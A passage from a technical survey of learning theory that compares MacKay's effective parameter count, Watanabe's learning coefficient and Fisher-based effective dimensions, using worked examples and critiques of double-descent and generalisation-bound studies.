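Watanabe estimated both coefficients by simulation for a larger network with three tanh units and 18 parameters, using data generated by a network with one unit. He drew 100 training sets of 200 examples each and took 2,000 posterior samples for each set. The average test loss was 0.0264 above that of the best parameters, and the average training loss was 0.0511 below it. His estimates were λ ≈ 5.6 and ν ≈ 7.9, while a regular model would have 9 for both. So 2λ is about 11 and 2ν is about 16, and using the gap to estimate 2λ would overstate 2λ by around 40%.

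In the same experiment, WAIC's estimate of the excess test loss averaged 0.0278, close to the true value. DIC's averaged −35.1 because the posterior mean was such a poor parameter setting. WAIC was accurate only on average, though. Across the 100 training sets, its correlation with the actual test loss was −0.87, so sets with lower WAIC tended to have higher test loss.

Experiments on a model whose λ is known exactly also support the formula λ/n. In *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007), the model multiplies two matrices to map six inputs to six outputs, and the true map has rank 3. With 500 examples and an inner dimension of 3, 4, 5 or 6, the formula predicts excess test losses of 0.027, 0.030, 0.032 and 0.034. The averages measured over 25 training sets were 3% to 5% higher, which is within sampling error. Raising the inner dimension from 3 to 6 doubled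 the number of parameters from 36 to 72 but increased λ only from 13.5 to 17.

### Bayesian prediction and a single trained network

The formulas λ/n and (λ − 2ν)/n apply to predictions averaged over the posterior, but people usually train one network and use only its predictions. Watanabe also showed that if that network were a random draw from the posterior, its expected excess loss would be (λ + ν)/n on test data and (λ − ν)/n on training data. The gap would still be 2ν/n, but the excess test loss would depend on ν as well as λ.

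Training normally seeks the parameters with the lowest loss, which differs from Bayesian prediction. For regular models that can reproduce the true distribution, these best-fitting parameters give the same training and test errors as Bayesian prediction, to leading order. Yamada and Watanabe warn that for singular models they give a far smaller training error and a far larger test error than Bayesian prediction does.

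The network w³x shows how this happens. Its slope w³ can take any value, so the best fit is the same as in ordinary one-parameter regression. Its expected excess test loss is 1/(2n), three times the Bayesian value of 1/(6n), and the gap between test and training loss is 1/n. Bayesian prediction does better here because a smooth prior on w puts much of its weight on slopes near zero, the true slope. The best fit depends only on which functions the network can compute, not on how much parameter volume each one occupies.

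Moody's count matches the gap between training and test error at the best fit. For w³x without weight decay, the count at the fitted parameter is 1, which matches the gap of 1/n, whereas 2λ = 0.33 and 2ν = 0.56 do not. The model w²x cannot have a negative slope, so its best fit is w = 0 in half of all training sets. The count is 0 in those sets and 1 in the others, and its average of ½ again matches the gap.

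The count works in these cases because the trace in Moody's formula measures how much each fitted value moves when its own answer changes. For Gaussian noise, the average of that trace gives the gap exactly, provided the fitted values do not jump as the data change. Large networks have many minima, so small changes in the data may well make the fitted values jump. Experiments that compare Hessian counts with the test error of single deep networks therefore do not measure λ directly. These include experiments on double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks grow.

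## Effective dimensionality in deep networks: Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020)

MacKay worked with networks of a few hundred parameters. Modern image classifiers have millions, often more than the number of training examples. As a network grows, its test error can fall, then rise as the network becomes just large enough to fit the training set perfectly, then fall again. Counting parameters does not explain this pattern. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named it double descent in 2019, although Manfred Opper and colleagues had described it thirty years earlier.

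Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, proposed that MacKay's count explains the second fall in test error in double descent. They called N_eff(z) the "effective dimensionality" and computed it from the Hessian of the training loss. They argued that among networks that fit the training data almost perfectly, those with a lower N_eff predict better, however many parameters they have. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the same explanation.

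### Posterior contraction

Maddox and colleagues begin with linear regression. They define posterior contraction as the parameters' total prior variance minus their total posterior variance. Each term of MacKay's count is the fraction by which the data reduce the variance along one eigenvector, so if every parameter has prior variance 1/α, the contraction is N_eff(α/n)/α, or N_eff times the prior variance.

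Suppose the model has more parameters than examples, d > n. Its predictions on the training inputs are Φw, where Φ has one row per example and one column per parameter. The matrix ΦᵀΦ has rank at most n, so at least d − n of the curvatures are zero. The posterior variance along the corresponding directions is still the prior variance, 1/α. With 200 examples and 1,000 parameters, at least 800 directions keep their prior variance, and N_eff cannot exceed 200.

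A second theorem states that moving the weights along a direction u with zero curvature changes none of the model's predictions on the training inputs. This is because uᵀΦᵀΦu = ‖Φu‖² = 0, so Φu = 0. Predictions on test inputs can still change. For example, if the only training example has features (1, 0), the data don't constrain the second weight, but the prediction for a test input (0, 1) depends only on that weight.

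In a linear model, a direction with zero curvature is flat at any distance because the squared error is exactly quadratic, but this is not necessarily true in a neural network. If the network fits every example exactly under squared error, the Hessian is JᵀJ/n, and moving along a direction with zero curvature leaves the outputs unchanged only to first order. The outputs can still change with the square of the distance, and the loss then rises with the fourth power. This happens in the network w²x at w = 0, where the count is 0 and 2λ is 1/2.

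### Moving along flat directions

To see how flat these directions are, Maddox and colleagues trained a classifier with 2,181 parameters on 1,000 points from a two-dimensional "Swiss roll" data set. The network was small enough for them to compute every eigenvector of its Hessian. They then moved the weights in a random direction within the span of the 500 flattest eigenvectors, by about 10, half the length of the weight vector. The network still gave every point the same label as before. A move of only 0.1 within the span of the three steepest eigenvectors substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

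They found a similar result in a convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters, trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Large parameter changes that avoided the steepest directions left more than 99% of the predicted labels unchanged on both training and test images.

The Swiss-roll experiment is good evidence that curvature varies by a very large factor across directions. For a quadratic loss, a random step of length s raises the loss on average by s²/2 times the mean curvature of the directions it is drawn from. Since s² is 10,000 times larger for a step of length 10 than for one of length 0.1, the longer step raises the loss by less on average only if the mean curvature of its directions is more than 10,000 times smaller.

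The experiment is weaker evidence about terms in the loss with higher powers of the distance, which matter for λ. A random step of 10 spread over 500 directions moves the weights by about 0.45 along each. If the loss rose as cu⁴ with distance u along each direction, the random step would raise it by about 60c, but a step of 10 along a single eigenvector would raise it by 10,000c. The experiment therefore supports leaving these directions out of N_eff, but does not measure how much they contribute to 2λ.

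### Double descent in a linear model

Maddox and colleagues next produced double descent in linear regression. They drew 200 random target values and made 20 informative features, each equal to the target plus noise. All other features were pure noise. As they added features, the test error rose to a peak and then fell, and they report that the effective dimensionality of the Hessian did the same. Wilson's explanation for the fall is that the signal spreads over more parameters, so the data determine each one less strongly.

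This explanation fails for MacKay's count with a fixed cutoff. ΦᵀΦ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the n × n matrix ΦΦᵀ. Adding a feature with values φ adds φφᵀ to ΦΦᵀ, which cannot lower any of its eigenvalues. Each term of the count increases with its eigenvalue, so adding features cannot lower N_eff. The reported fall must depend on something else that changed with the number of features, such as the cutoff or the scaling of the features. Allerbo and Schön (2026) later compared complexity measures in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* and also found that the effective number of parameters in linear regression changed in only one direction as they added features.

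The peak in test error comes from directions that the data determine weakly. Suppose the true relation is linear, the features are independent with variance 1, and training finds the weights of smallest norm that minimise the squared error. If s_i are the nonzero eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ, noise of variance σ² in the training targets adds σ² Σ 1/s_i to the expected test error. The smallest nonzero eigenvalues contribute the most to this sum but the least to N_eff.

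The table gives approximate values for 200 examples with Gaussian features, unit noise and a prior precision of 1, calculated from standard formulas for large random matrices.

| Features | N_eff | Rank minus N_eff | Test error added by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 190 | 180.7 | 9.3 | 21.1 |
| 210 | 190.3 | 9.7 | 22.2 |
| 400 | 199.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 199.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

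N_eff rises throughout, while the rank minus N_eff rises and falls with the test error. Maddox and colleagues prove that this difference equals the effective dimensionality of the matrix's inverse (with zero eigenvalues left at zero) at cutoff 1/z. In this example, double descent therefore follows the number of weakly determined directions rather than the number of well-determined ones.

The learning coefficient λ does not follow the test error either. The expected loss curves upwards in every direction, so 2λ equals the number of features. With 1,000 features, 2λ is 1,000, but N_eff cannot exceed 200 because the training loss on 200 examples can curve in at most 200 directions. λ describes the limit of many examples, and 200 examples for 1,000 parameters are far from that limit.

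Weight decay can remove the peak by replacing 1/s_i in the noise term with s_i/(s_i + α/β)², which stays bounded as s_i shrinks. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, similarly attribute the second fall to the prior on the model's parameters. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent is no longer expected with early stopping and similar regularisation. That may be why it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

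### ResNets and convolutional networks

In deep networks, training can change the curvatures in ways that the linear example does not cover. Maddox and colleagues trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, with different widths (numbers of channels in each layer) on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. As the width increased, the test loss showed double descent, and N_eff closely followed its second fall.

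Maddox, Benton and Wilson also trained a grid of convolutional networks with different widths and depths. Wide, shallow networks reached a low training loss but had a high test loss and a high N_eff. Deeper networks had a lower test loss and a lower N_eff. Parameter count was a poor guide to test loss, since networks with the same number of parameters could differ considerably in test loss.

The grid is a better test than the ResNet experiment. In the ResNet experiment, test loss falls steadily with width during the second descent, so any measure that also falls with width will correlate with it. On the grid, a measure must also account for differences in depth.

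For networks with a training loss below 0.1, the paper compares N_eff with several other measures. One is the path-norm, which uses only the sizes of the weights. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones, adds up the outputs and takes the square root. The correlations with test loss were:

| Experiment | N_eff | Path-norm | Logarithm of path-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
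| ResNet18s of varying width | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| The same with 20% of labels corrupted | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Convolutional networks of varying width and depth | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The logarithm of the path-norm did about as well as N_eff in the first experiment and better in the other two. Maddox and colleagues prefer N_eff because the path-norm has no direct connection to the function the network computes, and because its logarithm is sensitive to which network sizes are compared. These are fair reasons to favor N_eff as an explanation. Taking a logarithm does not change how a measure ranks the networks, yet here it raised one correlation from 0.56 to 0.94, so differences of a few hundredths between measures mean little. N_eff can predict test loss in these networks, but the results do not show that curvature is the reason.

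The claim also applies only once the training loss is close to zero, since a network can have a low N_eff simply because it has learned little. Before that point, larger networks have both a higher N_eff and a lower test loss, the reverse of the claimed relationship.

Differences in training loss can affect the count even among networks below the threshold of 0.1. In a two-class problem, the second derivative of the log loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the correct class. A loss of 0.1 on every example means p = 0.905 and a second derivative of 0.086. A loss of 0.001 means p = 0.999 and a second derivative of 0.001. Greater confidence alone could therefore make one network's curvatures about 86 times smaller than another's. If wider networks fit their training data more confidently, N_eff could fall with width for this reason, even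 if the data determine just as many aspects of the function.

### The cutoff and the missing eigenvalues

A ResNet's Hessian is far too large to store, so Maddox and colleagues used the Lanczos algorithm, which estimates the largest eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by vectors. They ran 100 steps, which gave about 100 eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue adds less than 1 to the count, so the N_eff they computed could not exceed about 100 for any of these networks.

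They argue that the missing eigenvalues would contribute negligibly. That depends on how many there are and on the cutoff. A million eigenvalues, each a thousandth of the cutoff, would together add about 1,000 to the count.

Maddox and colleagues also ran a check without this cap. On another two-dimensional problem, they trained networks small enough for them to compute every eigenvalue, and repeated each experiment 25 times. Test loss and N_eff both showed double descent as depth increased, and neither did as width increased. The cap alone therefore does not explain the agreement between N_eff and test loss, though the check does not show how large the full count would be for a ResNet.

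The cutoff z is a separate difficulty, because its value can change which network has the higher count. MacKay calculates z from the prior precision and the number of examples, and his update rule sets the precision. Maddox and colleagues leave z as a constant for the researcher to choose. Suppose one network has 10 curvatures of 100, another has 100 curvatures of 0.1, and all their other curvatures are zero. The counts are 9.1 and 1.0 at z = 10, but 10.0 and 90.9 at z = 0.01.

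### Later tests

Wang and Roberts (2023), in *SANE*, compared networks trained at different learning rates, including rates high enough to make training unstable. Across 225 networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the correlation between N_eff and validation loss was −0.15 at the end of training and −0.12 at the point where early stopping would have ended it. For 32 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlations ranged from −0.52 to −0.88. In these comparisons, networks with a lower N_eff tended to predict worse.

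Wang and Roberts varied how networks were trained, whereas Maddox and colleagues varied width and depth. For CIFAR-10, Wang and Roberts also computed the Hessian for only the layers nearest the output, which in one version held 0.2% of the parameters. During unstable periods, N_eff came close to the limit set by the number of Lanczos steps, which they took as a sign of a badly chosen cutoff. Their results are still good evidence that a relationship found by varying a network's size need not hold when its training is varied.

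They proposed multiplying the cutoff by the Hessian's second-largest eigenvalue, so multiplying all the curvatures by the same factor no longer affects the count. The correlation with validation loss then became 0.42 for the final Fashion-MNIST networks and between 0.76 and 0.94 for CIFAR-10. The improvement is consistent with the idea that the overall scale of the curvature, which confidence can change, had distorted the original measure.

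Estimates of λ need not fall with width either. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) studies networks with quadratic units that start to generalise long after fitting their training data. At the end of training, wider networks had proportionally higher estimates of λ, even though networks of every width generalised. Maddox and colleagues used different networks, so the two results do not conflict, but a fall in N_eff with width is not evidence that λ falls too.

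### Rescaling a network without changing its function

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection to curvature-based measures. It rests on the rescaling of ReLU units described in the first section, which changes a network's Hessian but not its function.

The two-weight network abx allows the same rescaling. When the true relation is y = x plus noise, the network's Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, a² + b², wherever ab = 1. With a cutoff of 2, the count is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5 at a = b = 1 and 100.01/(100.01 + 2) = 0.98 at a = 10, b = 0.1, though the network computes the same function at both points.

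Dinh and colleagues prove a general version for deeper ReLU networks, in which each layer's weights are multiplied by a separate positive factor and the factors multiply to 1. If the Hessian H at a minimum has rank r and the smallest layer has k weights, some choice of factors makes at least r − k eigenvalues arbitrarily large. N_eff can therefore come arbitrarily close to r − k, or exceed it, at any fixed cutoff. The rank does not change, because the new Hessian is DHD, where D is an invertible diagonal matrix.

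Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the parameterisation, but reply that they keep it fixed, as people do in practice, and compare only networks that share it. This defence is partly convincing, because training does not pick rescalings at random. In the two-weight example, weight decay favours a = b = 1, where a² + b² is smallest.

The reply is less convincing for networks of different widths and depths, which do not share a parameter space. ResNet18 also uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each channel to a standard size. Multiplying the weights just before this step by c leaves the function essentially unchanged but divides the curvatures along those weights by c². Weight decay and the learning rate affect the size of these weights, so they can also change the count. Wilson concedes that flatter solutions that do not generalise better are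 easy to construct, and that effective dimensionality is not a bound on test error.

Another response is to change how one measures distance between parameters. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) shows that Hessian-based measures become invariant if the metric, the rule for measuring distance, changes along with the coordinates. MacKay's prior plays a similar role when he rescales the axes to make the prior equally wide in every direction. But one must still choose an initial metric, and ordinary distance gives different counts at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

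*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proposes the Fisher matrix as the metric. If the truth is realisable, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of the expected loss at the best parameters, so every nonzero curvature measured relative to it is 1. MacKay's count then becomes r/(1 + z), which depends only on the rank r and the cutoff z and no longer reflects the sizes of the original nonzero curvatures.

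### Why the learning coefficient does not change

λ needs no choice of metric, because a smooth, invertible change of parameters stretches small volumes only by factors between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂. The factor at each point is the absolute value of the determinant of the map's first derivatives, which is continuous and never zero near the minimum. If V(ε) is the volume of old parameters near the minimum with expected loss within ε of it, and Ṽ(ε) is the volume of the corresponding new parameters, then

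c₁ V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂ V(ε).

The constants do not depend on ε, so both volumes shrink with the same exponent λ and multiplicity m. Lau and colleagues give this proof in an appendix. In the two-weight example, the map from (a, b) to (10a, b/10) takes a neighborhood of (1, 1) to a neighborhood of (10, 0.1) and leaves the loss unchanged, so λ is 1/2 at both points.

The volume does not have this invariance. Dinh and colleagues show that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and nonzero weights in both layers, the connected region of parameters whose loss is within any ε of the minimum has infinite volume, because it extends along the rescalings. The definition of λ avoids this by using a small ball around the minimum and keeping only the exponent. The LLC estimator is not guaranteed to be invariant at finite n, because its Gaussian pull depends on Euclidean distance from the trained parameter.

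The proof also requires the inverse map to be smooth. Replacing a weight w with w³ gives the same set of functions, but the inverse, a cube root, has infinite slope at zero. This is why λ could fall from 1/2 for the network wx to 1/6 for w³x when the true function was zero.

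## Effective dimension from the Fisher information matrix

MacKay's count uses the curvature at one trained parameter. *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension* (Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues, 2020) proposed a count for a whole region of parameters. It depends on how many different distributions in that region one could tell apart with n examples.

### Counting cubes

This effective dimension is based on the box-counting dimension used for fractals. Covering a line of length 1 takes 1/ε boxes of side ε, a unit square takes 1/ε², and a unit cube takes 1/ε³. If N(ε) is the number of boxes, the dimension is the limit of log N(ε) / log(1/ε) as ε goes to 0. Berezniuk and colleagues stop at a side of about 1/√n instead, because n examples cannot determine the parameters of a regular model much more finely than that.

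The Fisher information matrix F defines a distance on parameter space in which a small step u has length √(uᵀFu). A step that is long in Euclidean distance is short by this measure if it hardly changes the model's predictions.

Suppose the parameters fill a cube with edges of length 1, and the Fisher matrix is the same everywhere, with eigenvalues q_i along the edges. The i-th edge then has Fisher length √q_i. With boxes of side √(2π/n), and κ = n/2π, covering this edge takes √(κq_i) boxes, rounded up. Berezniuk and colleagues replace the rounding with the smooth expression √(1 + κq_i), which is close to 1 if q_i is far below 2π/n. Multiplying over all the directions and taking logarithms gives the effective dimension

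D_n = Σ log(1 + κq_i) / log κ.

If the Fisher matrix varies, they average the number of boxes over the region, which has volume V:

D_n = 2 log[ (1/V) ∫ √det(I + κF̂(w)) dw ] / log κ.

Here F̂ is the Fisher matrix rescaled so that its average trace equals the number of parameters d. The factor of 2π comes from minimum description length, which chooses the model that allows the shortest description of the data. Its penalty for a regular model is (d/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫ √det F dw. D_n combines the two terms into one number.

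### Relation to MacKay's count

The sum in D_n has the same form as MacKay's Occam penalty, ½ Σ log(1 + n h_i/α), with α = 2π. MacKay's count is twice the derivative of that penalty with respect to log n, whereas D_n is twice the penalty divided by log κ. A direction that the data have only recently determined therefore adds almost 1 to MacKay's count but much less to D_n.

The table applies both formulas to the basin from the second section, which has curvatures 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. These curvatures, rescaled to add up to 5, serve as the eigenvalues of a constant Fisher matrix. MacKay's count uses the cutoff 1/κ.

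| Examples | MacKay's count | D_n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.35 | 2.53 |
| 10,000 | 4.28 | 3.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.98 | 3.71 |

Both counts approach 5, but D_n does so very slowly. Once κq_i is large, a direction contributes about 1 + log q_i / log κ to D_n. With a million examples, a rescaled eigenvalue of 0.001 contributes 0.42 to D_n and 0.99 to MacKay's count. Berezniuk and colleagues found the same slow growth in small neural networks. In one with 55 parameters, D_n came close to 55 only when n was very large. They also point out that D_n need not rise steadily with n.

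Because of the rescaling, adding parameters that do nothing can increase D_n. A model with a single parameter has a rescaled eigenvalue of 1, and its D_n is almost exactly 1. Adding 999,999 such parameters raises that eigenvalue to a million, because the trace must equal d. With 10,000 examples, D_n is then 2.87, although the model can represent the same distributions as before.

### Experiments on whole models

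In *The power of quantum neural networks*, Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2020) used the measure to compare ordinary neural networks with networks that run on quantum computers. To prove a bound on the gap between training and test error, they changed κ to γn/(2π log n), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Their main comparison used networks with 40 parameters, four inputs and two outputs. They drew 100 random parameter settings for each network and computed the Fisher matrix at each setting. In the ordinary networks, most eigenvalues were practically zero and a few were very large. The eigenvalues of the quantum network were much more even, so it had the highest effective dimension at every n they considered. *Quantum Neural Networks for Cloud Cover Parameterizations in Climate Models* (2025) later applied the same method to networks for climate modelling, with 200 random settings per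 network.

Abbas and colleagues interpret a higher effective dimension as greater power to fit different functions. In a separate test with eight parameters, the quantum network reached an average training loss of 23% after 100 steps, compared with 38% for the ordinary network. This supports a link between evenly distributed eigenvalues and fast training. They did not compare test errors, so the result is not evidence about generalisation.

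To test generalisation, they trained an ordinary network with 880 weights to zero training loss on 1,000 points, then repeated this with more and more of the labels randomised. The effective dimension at the trained parameters rose, as a good measure of complexity should, because the network had to fit more noise.

### The region around a trained network

A whole-model average includes many parameter settings that training would never reach. Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dimension of machine learning models*, therefore restricted the average to a small ball around the trained parameters and called the result the local effective dimension. In practice they used the Fisher matrix at the centre of the ball instead of averaging. For one large network, sampling up to 1,000 points from a ball of radius 1/√n changed the result by about 0.002%.

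They trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. In one experiment they increased the number of parameters, from 20,000 to 100,000 for MNIST and from 500,000 to 10 million for CIFAR-10. The larger networks had lower generalisation error, and their local effective dimension was a smaller fraction of d.

That fraction can fall while the number of effective parameters rises. A CIFAR-10 network with about 10 million parameters had a fraction of 0.218, or 2.19 million effective parameters. The smallest CIFAR-10 network had only 500,000 parameters, and the rescaling keeps D_n from exceeding d by more than a tiny amount, so the effective number rose at least fourfold as generalisation improved. By contrast, Maddox and colleagues reported that MacKay's count fell as their networks grew wider.

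The figure of 2.19 million also depends heavily on K-FAC, the approximation Abbas and colleagues used. K-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Fisher matrix from two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. That part's eigenvalues are all the products of one eigenvalue from each matrix, so even a modest number of examples can produce a huge number of nonzero eigenvalues. With ten classes, the exact Fisher matrix on 60,000 training images has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues per image, or 540,000 in total. Even if these were all equal, D_n would be only about 770,000.

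Their second experiment kept the network size fixed and randomised between 20% and 100% of the training labels. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, generalisation error and the local effective dimension rose with the share of random labels. This is better evidence, because with d fixed the fraction and the count must move together. However, any measure that rises with label noise would also rise with generalisation error here. Wang and Roberts's results, described in the previous section, show that a measure can track generalisation in one kind of experiment and fail to in another.

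D_n has one clear advantage over MacKay's count with a fixed cutoff. It does not change when every eigenvalue is multiplied by the same factor, so a general rise in the network's confidence does not lower it. Rescaling only part of a network can still change D_n. For example, two separate copies of the network abx, each with its own input and with a = b = 1, have nonzero Fisher eigenvalues 2 and 2, and D_n is 2.19 with 10,000 examples. Changing one copy to a = 10, b = 0.1 leaves its function unchanged, but the eigenvalues become 100.01 and 2, and D_n falls to 1.84.

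### The limit of many examples

Abbas and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that, as n grows, D_n tends to r_max, the largest rank that the Fisher matrix takes anywhere in the region. At a point where the rank is r, the determinant of I + κF̂ is a product of r factors of the form 1 + κq_i, so its square root grows like κ^(r/2). For large κ, the points with the highest power of κ dominate the integral. Taking the logarithm of the integral, doubling it and dividing by log κ leaves r_max.

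Points of lower rank do not affect the limit if the set of points of highest rank has positive volume. That set has positive volume whenever the Fisher matrix is continuous, because eigenvalues that are nonzero at one point remain nonzero nearby.

If the Fisher matrix is also analytic, its rank equals r_max almost everywhere. Every ball then contains points of rank r_max, so the local effective dimension has the same limit whichever parameters training finds. Trained networks of the same architecture can therefore differ in local effective dimension only at finite n. ReLU networks are not analytic, and the rank of their Fisher matrix can vary across parameter space.

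### Two regression models

The learning coefficient behaves differently in the limit. Suppose the inputs x have mean square 1 and the true outputs y are Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

For the network f = w²x, the derivative with respect to w is 2wx, so the Fisher matrix is the single number 4w². Its rank is 0 at the best parameter, w = 0, and 1 everywhere else. The excess loss is ½w⁴, so 2λ = 1/2, as in the third section.

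The network f = (w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)x has three parameters, but they determine only one slope. Its Fisher matrix is 4wwᵀ, which has rank 0 at the origin and rank 1 elsewhere. The excess loss is ‖w‖⁴/2, so the parameters with excess loss below ε fill a ball of radius (2ε)^(1/4), whose volume is proportional to ε^(3/4). This gives λ = 3/4 and 2λ = 3/2.

The definition in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) allows a quick check. For these models, 2λ is the power s at which the integral of 1/|slope|^s over a neighbourhood of the origin first becomes infinite. The slope is the squared distance from the origin, so the integrand is 1/‖w‖^(2s). Its integral first becomes infinite at s = 1/2 in one dimension and at s = 3/2 in three.

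| Network | Fisher rank at the best parameter | Largest rank nearby | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w²x | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)x | 0 | 1 | 3/2 |

D_n tends to 1 for both networks, so its limit can be above or below 2λ. With k squares instead of three, 2λ would be k/2 while the limit stayed at 1, so the difference can be arbitrarily large. The rank at the best parameter is more closely tied to λ, since Muta and Imaizumi prove that the Hessian rank there never exceeds 2λ.

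The Fisher limit is 1 because each network's functions form a one-dimensional family. The value of 2λ also depends on how much parameter volume lies near the true function. In w²x, a large share of parameter values give slopes close to zero, so specifying a slope of zero takes little information. It takes more in the network with three squares, where only a small share of parameter values give such slopes.

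If the true relation were y = x plus noise, the two counts would be equal. The best parameters would be w = ±1 for the first network and a sphere of radius 1 for the second, and the Fisher rank and 2λ would both be 1 at all of these points. The limit of D_n is 1 whether the true slope is 0 or 1, but 2λ depends on the slope.

On any interval centred at w = 0, D_n for w²x is already 0.96 with 10,000 examples and κ = n/2π, so using a moderate n does not recover the smaller value. The width of the interval does not affect D_n because the rescaling cancels it.

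### The generalisation bounds and their conditions

Abbas and colleagues also use the box count to bound the gap between training and test error. They cover the parameters with small boxes, bound the chance of a large gap at the centre of each box, and add up these chances. If the loss varies over a range of 1, the chance that any parameter in the region has a gap above ξ is at most a constant times

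κ^(D_n/2) exp(−nξ²/2).

The first factor comes from the number of boxes and the second from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value.

The argument relies on the Fisher matrix changing slowly across each box. The theorems require the matrix to have full rank everywhere and its logarithm to have bounded derivatives. The network w²x violates both conditions. Its Fisher matrix is 4w², which is 0 at w = 0, and the derivative of log(4w²) is 2/w, which is unbounded near 0. Murfet and colleagues showed that ReLU networks violate the full-rank condition at every nontrivial setting.

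The 2020 paper acknowledges that the smoothness condition forces the Fisher matrix to have constant rank. To avoid this restriction, it divides the parameter space into small cells and replaces the model with an approximation whose Fisher matrix is constant in each cell. The resulting bound doesn't require full rank, but it applies to the approximation. It extends to the original model only if the cells are small enough to capture the changes in that model's Fisher matrix, and there is enough data to make the boxes smaller than the cells.

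Even where the conditions hold, the bound may be too weak to be useful. The 2021 paper evaluates it for an MNIST network with about 100,000 parameters and reports a right-hand side that is practically zero, but the values it lists do not give this result. For n = 500,000, it lists D_n = 23,474, γ = 0.003 and ξ = 0.00132, which make the first factor about e^34,000 and the second e^(−0.44). Their product is far greater than 1, so the bound gives no information about the probability.

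### The two-scale effective dimension

Datres, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *A two-scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models*, objected that the condition on the logarithm excludes overparameterised networks, whose Fisher matrices have many eigenvalues at or near zero. Two of them, Alessio Figalli and David Sutter, had also worked on the earlier measures. They divide the parameter space into cells of side ε^ζ, then cover each cell with smaller boxes of size ε. Here ζ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The two-scale effective dimension is

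ζd + (1 − ζ) log E[det(I + ε^(ζ−1) F̂^(1/2))] / log(ε^(ζ−1)),

where E is an average over parameters. With ζ = 0 this is nearly the measure of Abbas and colleagues. As ε shrinks, it tends to ζd + (1 − ζ)r_max.

Their bound requires the Fisher matrix, rather than its logarithm, to change at a limited rate. It also requires some conditions on the model's probabilities and the loss. The network w²x meets the rate requirement on any bounded interval. But the proof also needs ζ to be at least 2/3, so at least two thirds of the raw parameter count enters the measure directly. For a network with a million parameters and a largest Fisher rank of 1,000, the measure's limit is at least 667,000. Datres and colleagues say they can guarantee an informative bound only when there are many more examples than the model size requires, which is not usually the case in deep learning.

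The experiments set ζ = 0, where the theorem does not apply. They compared three networks of about 1,000 parameters each on forest cover data. The network with a layer of only two units had the lowest effective dimension. Of the other two, network A had the higher effective dimension at larger ε and network B at smaller ε. In training, A reached the lower loss with 10,000 examples and B with 100,000. More data correspond to a smaller ε, so these results suggest that a higher effective dimension goes with a lower loss, though only on the training data.

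### Fisher width

*Fisher Width* (Vu, 2026) also uses the Fisher matrix to measure a set of parameters, but by its Gaussian width instead of by counting boxes. The Gaussian width of a set T is the average, over random Gaussian vectors g, of the largest value of g · v for v in T. Fisher width applies the same formula after multiplying every v by F^(1/2), which gives more weight to directions that affect the predictions more. For a ball of radius ρ, the Fisher width is between 0.80ρ√(tr F) and ρ√(tr F).

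To separate the number of important directions from the overall scale, Vu defines the effective Fisher dimension as

tr F / q_max,

where q_max is the largest eigenvalue of F. It lies between 1 and the rank, and equals the rank only if all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Like D_n, it does not change if one multiplies the whole matrix by a constant. Unlike D_n, it uses the Fisher matrix at a single point and does not depend on n, so more data never bring it closer to the rank. For the basin with five curvatures it is 11.111/10, or 1.11, at every sample size.

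The ratio also depends on the units of the parameters. If both eigenvalues are 1, the ratio is 2. Measuring one parameter in units ten times as large changes the eigenvalues to 100 and 1, and the ratio becomes 1.01. Fisher width does not change if one transforms the set T along with the parameters. But this turns a ball into an ellipsoid, and the ratio is defined for balls.

Vu tested Fisher width on MNIST using logistic regression, ten-class logistic regression, and ridge regression. In logistic regression, the width of a ball of radius 1 rose from 0.03 without weight decay to 8.25 at the strongest setting. The width rises because weight decay makes the predictions less confident, which increases the Fisher matrix. MacKay's count would normally fall as weight decay increases, so Fisher width does not behave like an effective number of parameters in this setting.

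Vu also proves a bound on the generalisation gap that is proportional to Fisher width divided by √n. In the ten-class experiment, all 28 average gaps lay below a line of this form, but Vu chose the line's slope to fit the data, so this is a weak test. The theory assumes an invertible Fisher matrix. Vu leaves neural networks and a systematic test of the effective Fisher dimension to future work. In the two regression models, that dimension is undefined at the best parameter, where the Fisher matrix is zero, and equals 1 at every other point.

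## How far the Hessian rank fixes the learning coefficient

At a minimum of the expected loss, the Hessian rank r restricts the learning coefficient λ to a range. For an analytic loss with d parameters,

r ≤ 2λ ≤ r + (d − r)/2.

Each direction with positive curvature raises 2λ by exactly 1. The d − r directions with zero curvature together add between 0 and (d − r)/2. If r = d, 2λ equals d, its value for a regular model.

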